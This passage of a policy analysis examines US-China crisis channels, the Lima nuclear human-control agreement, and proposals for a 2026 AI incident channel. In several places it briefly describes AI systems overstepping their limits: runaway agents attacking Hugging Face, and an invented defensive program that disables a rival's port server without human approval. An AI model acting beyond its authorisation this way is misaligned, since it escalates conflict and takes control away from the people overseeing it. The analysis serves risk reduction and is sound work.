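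Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, as soon as the balloon was down, but Wei did not take the call. Five days later China's defence ministry said the Americans had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Through diplomatic channels, however, American officials had raised the balloon with the Chinese embassy on 1 February, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had spoken to the senior diplomat Wang Yi two days later. The two countries' defence ministers did not speak again until April 2024, by which time China had replaced its minister twice.

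American officials gradually revised part of their view. Within two weeks, they were telling reporters that unusual winds might have pushed the balloon off its intended course. In June the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States. In September General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, said the winds had probably carried it there. American officials still considered it a spy balloon, so they never accepted China's whole explanation, but the part about the wind may well have been true. They revised their view using their own tracking and the wreckage, without any information from the defence ministers' telephone line.

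Suspicion also led the Americans to adjust their radars to pick up small, slow objects, and fighters shot down three more objects within days. President Biden then said these were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

### Why Chinese officials wait

Carla Freeman points out that Chinese officials wait for the top leaders to settle on a response, which may explain some of these silences. An official who answers the telephone before then may say something the leaders later contradict, while waiting carries little personal risk.

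Her account fits the first hours after the Hainan collision best and explains less of what happened in 1999. Vice President Hu Jintao spoke about the bombing on television on 9 May, so the leadership had a public position within two days, yet Jiang waited another five days before talking to Clinton. By then he may have been refusing the call to show anger. In 2023 the defence ministry said openly that it had refused a call, and gave a reason. China had already cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

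An unanswered call can therefore mean either that China's leaders have not decided what to say or that they have decided not to talk. American officials may be unable to tell which, and may mistake indecision for hostility. If Freeman is right, neither a new telephone line nor the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 would shorten the wait unless someone had authority to answer before the leaders met.

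Americans can be slow to ask as well. They tracked the balloon for four days before raising it with the Chinese embassy, and no public account of the 2026 case mentions an attempt to ask Beijing about the cargo. Even the 12 hours that Prueher's embassy waited in 2001 might be too long when a boarding party is already preparing to leave.

### What so few cases can show

If CNN's sources are right, the cargo-ship case shows that a chatbot's mistake can bring American forces close to a confrontation with China, but not how often this happens. One near miss in a season would be alarming if analysts had written 1,000 reports with AI, and much less so if they had written ten million. The Pentagon has not published the number. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also mentioned comparable earlier errors, so the known case is probably not the only one. To learn whether AI makes such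 mistakes more common, researchers would also need to know how often analysts working without it send false reports up the chain of command.

The earlier crises are also a poor sample, because people remember serious, lasting misunderstandings like those over Belgrade and Hainan, while a mistake that two officers cleared up in a short call would rarely reach a newspaper. The three failures show that China sometimes leaves a channel unused, but they can't be used to estimate how often channels work. They also predate current AI, so nobody knows whether Chinese leaders would respond faster or slower to an accident that Washington blamed on software.

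Such mistakes are also publicized unevenly. Four people told American reporters about an embarrassing American mistake. The Chinese press would be much less likely to report that a Chinese analyst had made the same mistake about an American ship, so the absence of such stories is no evidence that the PLA checks its chatbots more carefully than the US military does.

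## How unofficial findings reached government talks, 2019 to 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI systems, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already agreed on almost the same principle. This is the closest known match between a conclusion of the unofficial talks and an agreement between the two governments, and supporters of the dialogue cite it as a success.

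### What the two presidents agreed in Lima

Lonergan quotes the White House's record of the meeting, in which the two sides accepted "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The phrase covers only that decision, not the warning before it or the transmission of the order afterwards.

The Pentagon had already set itself a wider rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Using a warning system that no person checked would break that rule but not the Lima agreement.

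Some people have since described the agreement more broadly. At the Brookings webinar of January 2025, Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, said that "we've got human control over nuclear weapons". Colin Kahl, who led the American team, stayed close to the original wording at the same event and spoke of human control over "nuclear launch decisions". A listener could take Forrest's version to mean that both countries had promised to keep AI out of their nuclear forces altogether. If China later put AI into its early-warning radars, an American who knew only that version might wrongly accuse Beijing of breaking the agreement.

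### Whether the experts brought it about

Kahl said the participants were proud that the two presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not claim that the presidents got it from them. Forrest did make that claim, telling the webinar that the agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary".

The dates weaken Forrest's claim. The two teams published their glossaries in August 2024, less than three months before Lima and almost two years after the Pentagon's review. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment. So the American government already held this position, and was pressing China to adopt it, before either glossary came out.

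Kahl did not say when the experts first agreed on the principle, so they may not have reached it before the Pentagon did. They may even have got the idea from the US government. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when it issued the 2022 review, and he joined the dialogue after leaving government. If former officials bring a government's position to an expert meeting and two presidents later adopt it, outsiders may conclude that the presidents learned it from the experts.

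It is unclear why China accepted in November a commitment that Dean was still asking it to make in May. The dialogue may have helped. CISS was well connected, since its chair when the talks began in 2019 was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Chinese experts who had heard Americans explain the principle in private could have told officials that it was not a trap, but no Chinese official is known to have said that this happened. Beijing also gave up little by agreeing, because leaders who keep tight control of their nuclear forces would be unlikely to want software to decide when to use them. With that interest in common, the two governments could have reached the agreement without the dialogue.

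### Why the Geneva meeting went badly

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months before Lima. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve, but he gave no examples. Hass had left government years earlier, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him.

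In statements after the meeting, American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions against China in AI. American officials had told reporters beforehand that those restrictions were not up for negotiation. So the Chinese came partly to protest against a policy that the Americans refused to discuss.

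The choice of delegates also suggests that China treated the meeting as one more item in its relations with Washington, while the Americans treated it as a technical discussion. The United States sent Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

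Both governments described the meeting as constructive, and the Chinese statement contains nothing to support Hass's complaint about preparation. A Chinese diplomat might say that the agenda was clear enough and that the Americans disliked part of it. If so, better preparation would have made the meeting calmer, but the two governments would still have disagreed about export controls.

According to Xiao Qian's remarks at the webinar, the unofficial teams had by then learned the importance of agreeing on their dialogue's objectives, especially as trust between the two countries declined. They had also exchanged memos before their early meetings. Officials might have discovered the mismatch before they flew to Geneva if they had exchanged written agendas in the same way. If the experts gave this advice to their governments, it had little visible effect.

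The official talks on AI were held only once, so they are also an unlikely source of the Lima agreement. The presidents' staffs more likely settled its wording while preparing for the summit.

### From Beijing to New York

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try talks on AI again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details. Officials in both countries had become more worried since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

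Hass observed that the two leaders had announced the talks knowing they would meet again in September, which gave their officials a deadline. He expected the talks to start with the use of AI in cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure. R. David Edelman added that the Chinese were concerned about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he wondered whether Trump and Xi could discuss anything so sensitive. In most of the dialogue's scenarios, one country's weapon harms the other. Hackers and terrorists threaten both governments, so neither has to admit a fault of its own to discuss them.

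Some Americans wanted the talks for reasons that Beijing would not welcome. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that the United States learns through dialogue where China is going with AI and where it is failing. Without dialogue, she said, the Americans could no longer understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to disclose as little as possible about accidents.

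The Chinese government said little in advance. When a reporter asked on 7 September about rumours of an AI dialogue within weeks, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on the subject, according to Xinhua.

The talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for about eight hours, and they mostly discussed trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called the discussion of AI the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The earlier Geneva talks were not part of those consultations.

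According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". Lü Ningsi, a commentator for the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, noted in *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026) that the Americans kept export controls off the mechanism's agenda. At least for their own side, they had settled in advance the question that had divided the delegations in Geneva.

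According to Lü, the two governments also described the meeting differently. The Americans publicized specific results, partly for voters at home, while the Chinese confirmed that a discussion had taken place and spoke about principles, to avoid committing to details too early. Lü considered this normal for both. An American unfamiliar with the Chinese practice might take China's silence on specifics as a lack of interest.

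Neither He nor Bessent runs a military, and published accounts of the New York talks name no defence officials. Afterwards Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC what he hoped the two countries would discuss. His examples of the main risks, quoted by the Hong Kong Economic Journal in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), were runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. Bessent also described an attack by out-of-control OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and blamed the company's managers. CNN had reported the cargo-ship case two days before the New York talks, but Bessent's examples did not include mistakes by a government's own armed forces.

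In the same month, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which proposes safeguards in the Brookings–Tsinghua tradition. The paper could hardly have shaped an American position that officials were already presenting to the Chinese, although Sisson and Jiang may have shared their ideas with officials earlier. It also concerned weapons, which Bessent did not name as a subject.

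### Two texts from one summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what the two sides had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
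| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun to call the technology "super intelligence". The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government kept writing "AI" in its own text, so either it had not agreed to the new name or it thought the name was only for American documents. In Xinhua's report of the next summit, in November, Xi spoke about AI and Trump about "super intelligence".

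The difference in names can mislead anyone who doesn't know that both mean the same thing, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system that outperforms people at almost everything. Someone who read the American text with that meaning in mind would think the channel was only for extreme emergencies and did not cover an accident with a simple patrol drone. Officials who took part in the summit are unlikely to make this mistake, but a duty officer who joins the work three years later might, particularly if the next president goes back to saying "AI".

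The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had written parallel glossaries because they knew a word could have two meanings. Here the governments used different terms for the same thing, and neither explained the other's term in its published text.

The Chinese government's 2026 account of the summit also contained a broader version of the Lima principle, which Lonergan quotes as "AI must be kept under human control." This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it does not identify any decision that a person has to make. A government could break the Lima agreement by letting a machine order a nuclear strike, but it is hard to think of a specific act that would clearly break the broader version. The White House's passage on the new dialogue has no such sentence.

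Lonergan points out that the agreement includes no means of enforcement or verification. The governments also have not published the rules of the incident channel. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that no public statement identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models.

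The phrase "its models" suggests the products of companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at the same summit the two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. A collision between a drone and a patrol boat might therefore fall under the military arrangement, and loss of control over a commercial model under the AI channel. Some incidents, such as the cargo-ship case, would fit both, and the published texts don't specify which one an official should use to warn Beijing.

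Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more optimistic. He told the Associated Press that the focus on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents. The people who hold those meetings would then have to work out the missing details. According to Xinhua, Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the government dialogue on AI, but stressed that the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology.

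### The exchange due in November

Bessent spoke on 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own unofficial security talks. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before companies release them, and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The purpose was partly to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems", close to the reason Chris Meserole and Xiao gave for starting the unofficial dialogue in 2019.

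Bessent used the phrase "human judgment" about the technology in general, and did not mention the armed forces in the published parts of his speech. The phrase could also apply to weapons, since the Pentagon uses it in its directive on autonomous weapons. Chinese officials normally speak of human control instead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but Xinhua did not report a session of the AI dialogue. Trump told the same gathering of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according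 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained.

It is therefore uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. In early December, reports of it and the names of attendees were hard to find. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or missed the date. There is also no public evidence that military AI was on the agenda.

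At the January 2025 webinar, Lu Chuanying had suggested one possible reason for leaving weapons out of the talks, if they were left out. Lu, who studies cyberspace as well as AI, recalled that governments had spent years on rules for how states should behave online. They could not verify who followed the rules, so they ended up accusing each other of irresponsibility. Lu thought AI safety offered better prospects because it was more technical and no government wanted systems to get out of control. Treasury and trade officials can discuss how to test a commercial model without accusing anyone, but they would find that harder if the question were which navy's drone had opened fire.

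### How much influence unofficial talks have

Hass told Edelman he had met scepticism about Track 2 both in government and after he left. The participants lack authority, and it is difficult to show that any policy would have been different without them.

Edelman answered that such talks give governments deniability and leave them free to use part of what the experts produce or none of it. He compared this with a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity he had taken part in. Its members tried to anticipate where policy was heading and find common ground, but governments could still walk away.

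The UN group's influence is easier to trace than that of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Governments chose the group's members, and in 2015 the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the group's report. Anyone can compare that report with the resolution and see what passed from one to the other. The dialogue left no similar record. A government that can deny any connection to an idea is also unlikely to announce where it found the idea, so the deniability that Edelman values makes influence hard to prove and exaggerated claims, such as Forrest's about the glossary, hard to disprove.

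Lu complained that states had agreed on responsible behaviour in cyberspace and then accused each other of ignoring it. By that standard, moving a phrase from an expert paper into a presidential statement achieves little unless someone acts differently afterwards.

Some unofficial groups can show that officials heard them. The Americans who met Chinese experts in Thailand in 2024 consulted the Pentagon before the talks and planned to do so again afterwards, which shows contact but not influence. Stronger evidence would be an unusual idea or phrase that experts used before a government adopted it, or an official's statement that an expert's argument had changed a decision. The incident channel isn't distinctive enough to be evidence of the first kind. Kahl proposed in 2025 that the two countries draw up a joint list of AI failures and incidents, but the general idea of warning a rival about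 an accident dates back at least to 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face also gave American officials their own reasons to want a channel in 2026.

Xiao made a more modest case for the dialogue at the webinar, saying that governments might not yet be ready to discuss military AI directly, so scholars should do the research in advance. More than 20 Chinese experts had contributed, even if they could not attend every discussion. On this view, the talks succeed if trained people and prepared material are available when governments want them, even if nobody can connect a particular sentence to a particular meeting.

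This defence has the advantage of not depending on secret influence, and the events of 2026 offer a first test of it. The experts kept up their public work as the official talks resumed. Edelman and Xiao presented the dialogue together at a United Nations conference in Geneva that summer. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a discussion Brookings held in October about practical steps for the governments. But the officials who led the new talks came from finance and trade, and the experts had prepared mostly to discuss weapons.

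Politics can also interrupt the preparation. Xiao said that meetings became harder to hold whenever Washington announced more sanctions. The dialogue survived those periods, but this pattern means that experts find it hardest to meet when the two governments trust each other least, which is also when a misread accident is more dangerous.

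## Proposed remedies and whether they fit the friction points

When the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, they did not publish what a message should contain or who should answer it. Participants in the unofficial talks had been making proposals on such matters since 2025, and other experts have added their own. Some proposals would correct a misperception, for example by showing one navy how the other tests its drones. Others would limit the harm from one, for example by persuading a government that wrongly suspects an attack to wait six hours before it retaliates.

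| Friction point | Proposed remedy | What it would mainly do |
|---|---|---|
| An accident looks like an attack | A military hotline, or a narrower channel for clarifying anomalies | Limit harm in the first hours |
| | A standing dialogue that reviews incidents afterwards | Correct beliefs between crises |
| The same words mean different things | A shared definition of human control and a joint list of incident types | Correct a misperception |
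| Each side doubts the other's safety practice | An exchange of testing principles, without code | Correct part of a misperception |
| An unfamiliar deployment looks threatening | Advance notice of exercises that use AI | Correct a misperception, if the notice is honest |
| Each side fears for its nuclear command | Limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks | Limit harm |
| A faked message passes for a real one | Verification of official channels | Prevent a new misperception |

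Lonergan classes the official channel and talks as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She does not count them as arms control because they would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of AI power between them. Most of the experts' proposals fall into the same category. Governments can accept such measures fairly easily, but they can also drop them easily because ignoring a hotline, for example, does not violate a treaty.

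### An accident that looks like an attack

Tianjiao Jiang has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne. He worries that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option matters because engineers may need days to find a fault, and a government that waited for their findings would call too late.

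Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, also suggests modeling the handling of accidents with uncrewed vehicles and spacecraft on the International Civil Aviation Organization's investigation procedures. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was built and registered take part. The aim is to prevent another crash, without assigning blame. Similar rules might ease the problem raised in the Thailand talks, where neither country would let the other lead an investigation into its weapons. But a military drone holds more secrets than an airliner, and in the South China Sea the two governments would first have to agree on whose waters the accident happened in.

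A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, review the record since 1999 and find that Beijing rarely uses crisis channels during a crisis. The case most like an AI accident dates from 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American uncrewed underwater vehicle. The ship acknowledged American radio requests to return the vehicle and then ignored them, and neither side appears to have used the defence telephone link the two militaries had agreed on in 2008.

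Freeman and McFarland attribute this partly to Chinese leaders' view of such channels as "seatbelts for speeders", which embolden the Americans to take risks near China. Fortune (2023) reported a similar suspicion, that Washington uses hotlines to talk its way out of the consequences of its own provocations. Chinese experts also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick exchange of explanations could deprive Beijing of that opportunity. If these accounts are right, better equipment will make little difference. A Pacific Forum commentary (2022) argued that another hotline "isn't the answer" and would raise false hopes of settling disputes faster.

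The defence telephone link has had at least one clear success. In the autumn of 2020, General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the American election. Freeman and McFarland note that China then thought American military action might be imminent, and appeared to welcome the call. In 2023, by contrast, American officials called after shooting down the balloon, when the military action was already over. Chinese leaders may therefore be readier to hear about an accident if they fear that another strike is coming. Unofficial contacts also helped in 2020 by passing Chinese concerns to the Pentagon.

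To get around the silence, Freeman and McFarland favour a text-based hotline, an idea they take from the risk analyst Christian Ruhl. A junior Chinese officer could acknowledge a message without replying to it, so Washington would know it had arrived while leaders in Beijing decided what to say. The first American–Soviet hotline also used text, partly to give leaders time to read carefully before responding.

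American officials can reduce the danger without Chinese help. The Quincy Institute's manual *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which draws on the simulations Michael Swaine and Iain Johnston ran with Chinese partners, advises them not to assume that an unanswered first call to Beijing is a hostile gesture. Following this advice may help them avoid one misperception.

### What a message about an anomaly could contain

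In his chapter of Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian proposes a narrower role for the channel. The two sides would use it only to verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading" (a spoofed message or signal has a faked source), and leave the question of blame for later. The minimal template he suggests includes the time window, the affected sector, the sender's preliminary confidence about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain the problem.

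In an invented incident, a defensive program on Country A's naval network detects what looks like an intrusion from Country B at about 02:00. Without human approval, it traces the traffic to a server at one of B's ports and disables the server, which schedules cargo ships but also carries messages for B's navy. A's duty officers notice at 02:40, shut the program down at 02:50, write to B at 03:15 and send an update at 06:00.

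| Item | First message, 03:15 | Second message, 06:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | From about 02:00 to 02:50 | From 02:04 to 02:50 |
| Affected sector | One port server, possibly more | The same server; no others found |
| Confidence in attribution | High that A's program disabled the server; low about who sent the traffic that triggered it | Unchanged |
| Signs of spoofing | Not yet checked | The traffic used addresses in B, but its timing suggests that an outsider faked them |
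| Steps to contain it | Program shut down on the network where it acted | Program shut down on all of A's naval networks |

B's engineers can check much of this against their own records. They know when the server failed and whether others failed too. If they find that the program was still active at four o'clock, they will know that A was lying or had lost control of it. They can also use the entry on spoofing as a reason to look for a third party that wanted the two countries to fight. The exchange has not required anyone to make or accept an apology.

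Suppose B's government put the chance of a deliberate attack at 70 percent before the messages arrived. It thinks its records would match the messages with probability 0.8 if A is telling the truth, and 0.3 if A ordered the attack and is lying, since an attacker might also stop after an hour. If the records match, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to 0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 47 percent. B still has good reason to be suspicious, but the case for retaliating at once is weaker.

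Dong Ting describes the Cold War hotline in similar terms in another chapter of the same study. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, and their leaders used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong writes that it more than once gave both sides a few hours to avoid an irreversible decision, though it resolved no fundamental dispute.

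A weakness of Qi's template is that A must admit its software can reach into B's ports. Many governments would rather say nothing and hope that B blames its own equipment, as Iran did when Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges. But the template doesn't require A to describe the software's code, and an officer can fill it in before political leaders have settled on a position. Acting this early could shorten China's silences, but only if Beijing authorised its officers in advance. Freeman and McFarland warn that junior Chinese officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence.

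### A dialogue that continues between incidents

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a permanent body to do work that can't be done in the middle of a crisis. Through it, the two countries would draw up shared definitions, routinely exchange information about risks and incidents, agree on how to notify each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives.

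Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The maritime talks and existing defence channels would be adapted to handle drone collisions and other physical military accidents. Officials would then have a clearer rule about where to report a rammed patrol boat than the September 2026 agreements provide.

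The maritime agreement has a mixed record, however. It was three years old when the two aircraft collided near Hainan, and it didn't prevent the 11-day standoff that followed. China cancelled meetings under the agreement, among others, in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. The agreement has lasted mostly in the sense that the two sides return to it. Freeman and McFarland find the same pattern in military contacts generally, with China suspending them in a crisis and renewing them afterwards.

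A standing dialogue is therefore a poor substitute for a hotline. Unlike a hotline, though, it could let engineers from both countries go through the records months after an accident and establish that the software really had failed. A government that had privately assumed an attack would then have a reason to interpret the next incident differently.

### Words that mean different things

Jiang has called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". His May 2026 paper proposes a more modest first step, in which officials at all levels compare their definitions and the measures they use to maintain control. Colin Kahl wanted a joint taxonomy of AI failures and incidents, as well as agreed definitions of the government actions in Sisson's model, such as an "accidental/unauthorized disruption of function".

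These proposals fit their friction point better than most, because the misperception is a wrong belief about what someone means. The two expert teams define loss of control differently. A taxonomy could replace the phrase with separate entries for a drone that has left its route but still obeys its operator, one that no longer obeys, and one that has stopped communicating. A duty officer would report the entry that applied, so the rival would not have to guess whether anyone could still stop the drone.

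Loose wording in a joint text can still hide disagreements. But states should find it easier to agree on types of incident than on principles, and easier to test whether they agree. Each side could classify the same 20 invented incidents without consulting the other, and they could then work on the ones they classified differently.

Human control is harder to define jointly, since any definition would affect which weapons each military could use. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the 2024 agreement on nuclear launch decisions has drawn attention away from the ways AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. A shared definition that covered only the final approval would not address that problem either.

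Kahl also suggested a pledge that avoids the general definition. It would require a person to authorise any use of a weapon in peacetime encounters, such as when fighters intercept an aircraft or one navy's ships shadow another's. Officers could understand this rule without a glossary, but a ship with an automatic air-defence gun would have to switch it to manual whenever the rival was near, and would respond a few seconds later if a real missile came.

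The pledge should make accidental shots rarer. But if a weapon did fire by itself, a rival that believed the pledge would be more likely to conclude that someone had ordered the shot. Governments that adopted the pledge would therefore have a greater need for a channel to explain accidents.

### Doubts about a rival's safety practice

Kahl proposed that the two militaries share their principles for testing AI in intelligence, command and weapons systems, and how they document the process, but not the code. A navy might explain that it tests its uncrewed boats in bad weather and under jamming, that an office independent of the builders reviews the results, and that a certain kind of failure stops deployment. It would keep secret how much jamming the boats could withstand.

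Such an exchange could correct the belief that a rival has no serious testing process. That would be valuable if each side is tempted to rush mainly because it expects the other to rush. But a government can write good principles and then skip the tests, and Kahl himself doubted that the two countries could easily verify agreements about military AI. He presented his list as "no-regrets" measures, meaning that each country should benefit a little even if the other did less than it had promised.

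Stronger checks are still only proposals. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief, calls for joint verification mechanisms and incident notification between the United States and China, and describes both as urgent. Inspectors would face the familiar problem that evidence of how well a weapon works also helps an enemy defeat it.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a partial solution to the problem of secrecy. Because private companies developed much of the technology, the standards and practices for testing it are already partly public, and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programs. The paper also argues that militaries take years to absorb a new technology, so the rules would not go out of date as quickly as the models do.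 This is its answer to the complaint that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up.

Public standards will be more useful for some systems than others. A test of whether a language model invents facts could apply to the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, but would be little use for testing a torpedo. The two governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Officials could start with the models that companies sell to both civilian and military customers.

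Chinese participants in the dialogue are more hesitant about weapons. Qi mentions limited sharing of testing practices only as something that could "perhaps even" happen in the future. In the same 2026 study, Sun Chenghao advises the governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into technical cooperation between their militaries. Even a successful exchange might change less than its supporters hope. In the Stanford wargame, American-leaning experts showed no detectable response to large differences in the accuracy of their own weapon, so they might also pay little attention to information about a rival's weapon.

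### Deployments that look threatening

A swarm of 200 drones taking off from the Chinese coast could be an exercise or the start of an attack on Taiwan. Kahl wants each country to announce peacetime exercises that involve drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and to share afterwards what it learned about safety. Sun would also have them give notice of new deployments. The two militaries could build on a non-binding memorandum they signed in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities.

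An attacker can also give notice of an exercise. Russia said its exercises with Belarus would end on 20 February 2022. The troops stayed, and four days later some of them invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory. A government that treated every announced exercise as harmless would make a surprise attack easier.

A notice is more useful if rivals treat it as a set of claims to check. If China announced 200 drones for five days, the United States could use satellites to check whether there were more than 200 and whether they left on time. European governments developed this approach during the Cold War. Thirty-five states agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. At Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections, which let a rival compare the notice with what its inspectors saw.

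Requiring states to give notice of AI-enabled exercises would work badly, because outsiders can count drones but can't see what controls them. As armed forces add AI to most of their equipment, almost any exercise could qualify, and the notices would become too numerous to be informative. A threshold based on the number of uncrewed vehicles operating together would avoid both problems, though it would miss software that helps a headquarters choose targets.

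Codes of conduct may not address Beijing's complaint. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders want American operations near China to stop and think such codes legitimise them. Warning China about the next American exercise there would not correct a Chinese misperception, because China already knows what the Americans are doing and objects to it.

### Threats to nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn, direct and connect nuclear forces. The Quincy Institute's manual warns that Beijing would be extremely sensitive to any attack on them because it might look like the start of an attempt to disarm China. Three participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have proposed limits.

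According to AsiaOne, Melanie Sisson argued in the September 2026 paper for Brookings that only humans should be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack would struggle to tell if it had. Kahl wanted the two governments to supplement the 2024 agreement with a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. Jiang wanted them not to attack AI systems inside NC3, including by data poisoning (corrupting the data a system depends on), and to forbid AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command.

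These proposals sound alike but would rule out different things.

| Action | Sisson's rule | Kahl's pledge | Jiang's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI program attacks NC3 without orders | Forbidden | Unclear, since nobody chose to use it | Forbidden |
| An officer orders an AI program to attack NC3 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the target is an AI system |
| Hackers working without AI poison the data of an AI warning system | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
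| Hackers working without AI cut an ordinary NC3 communications link | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

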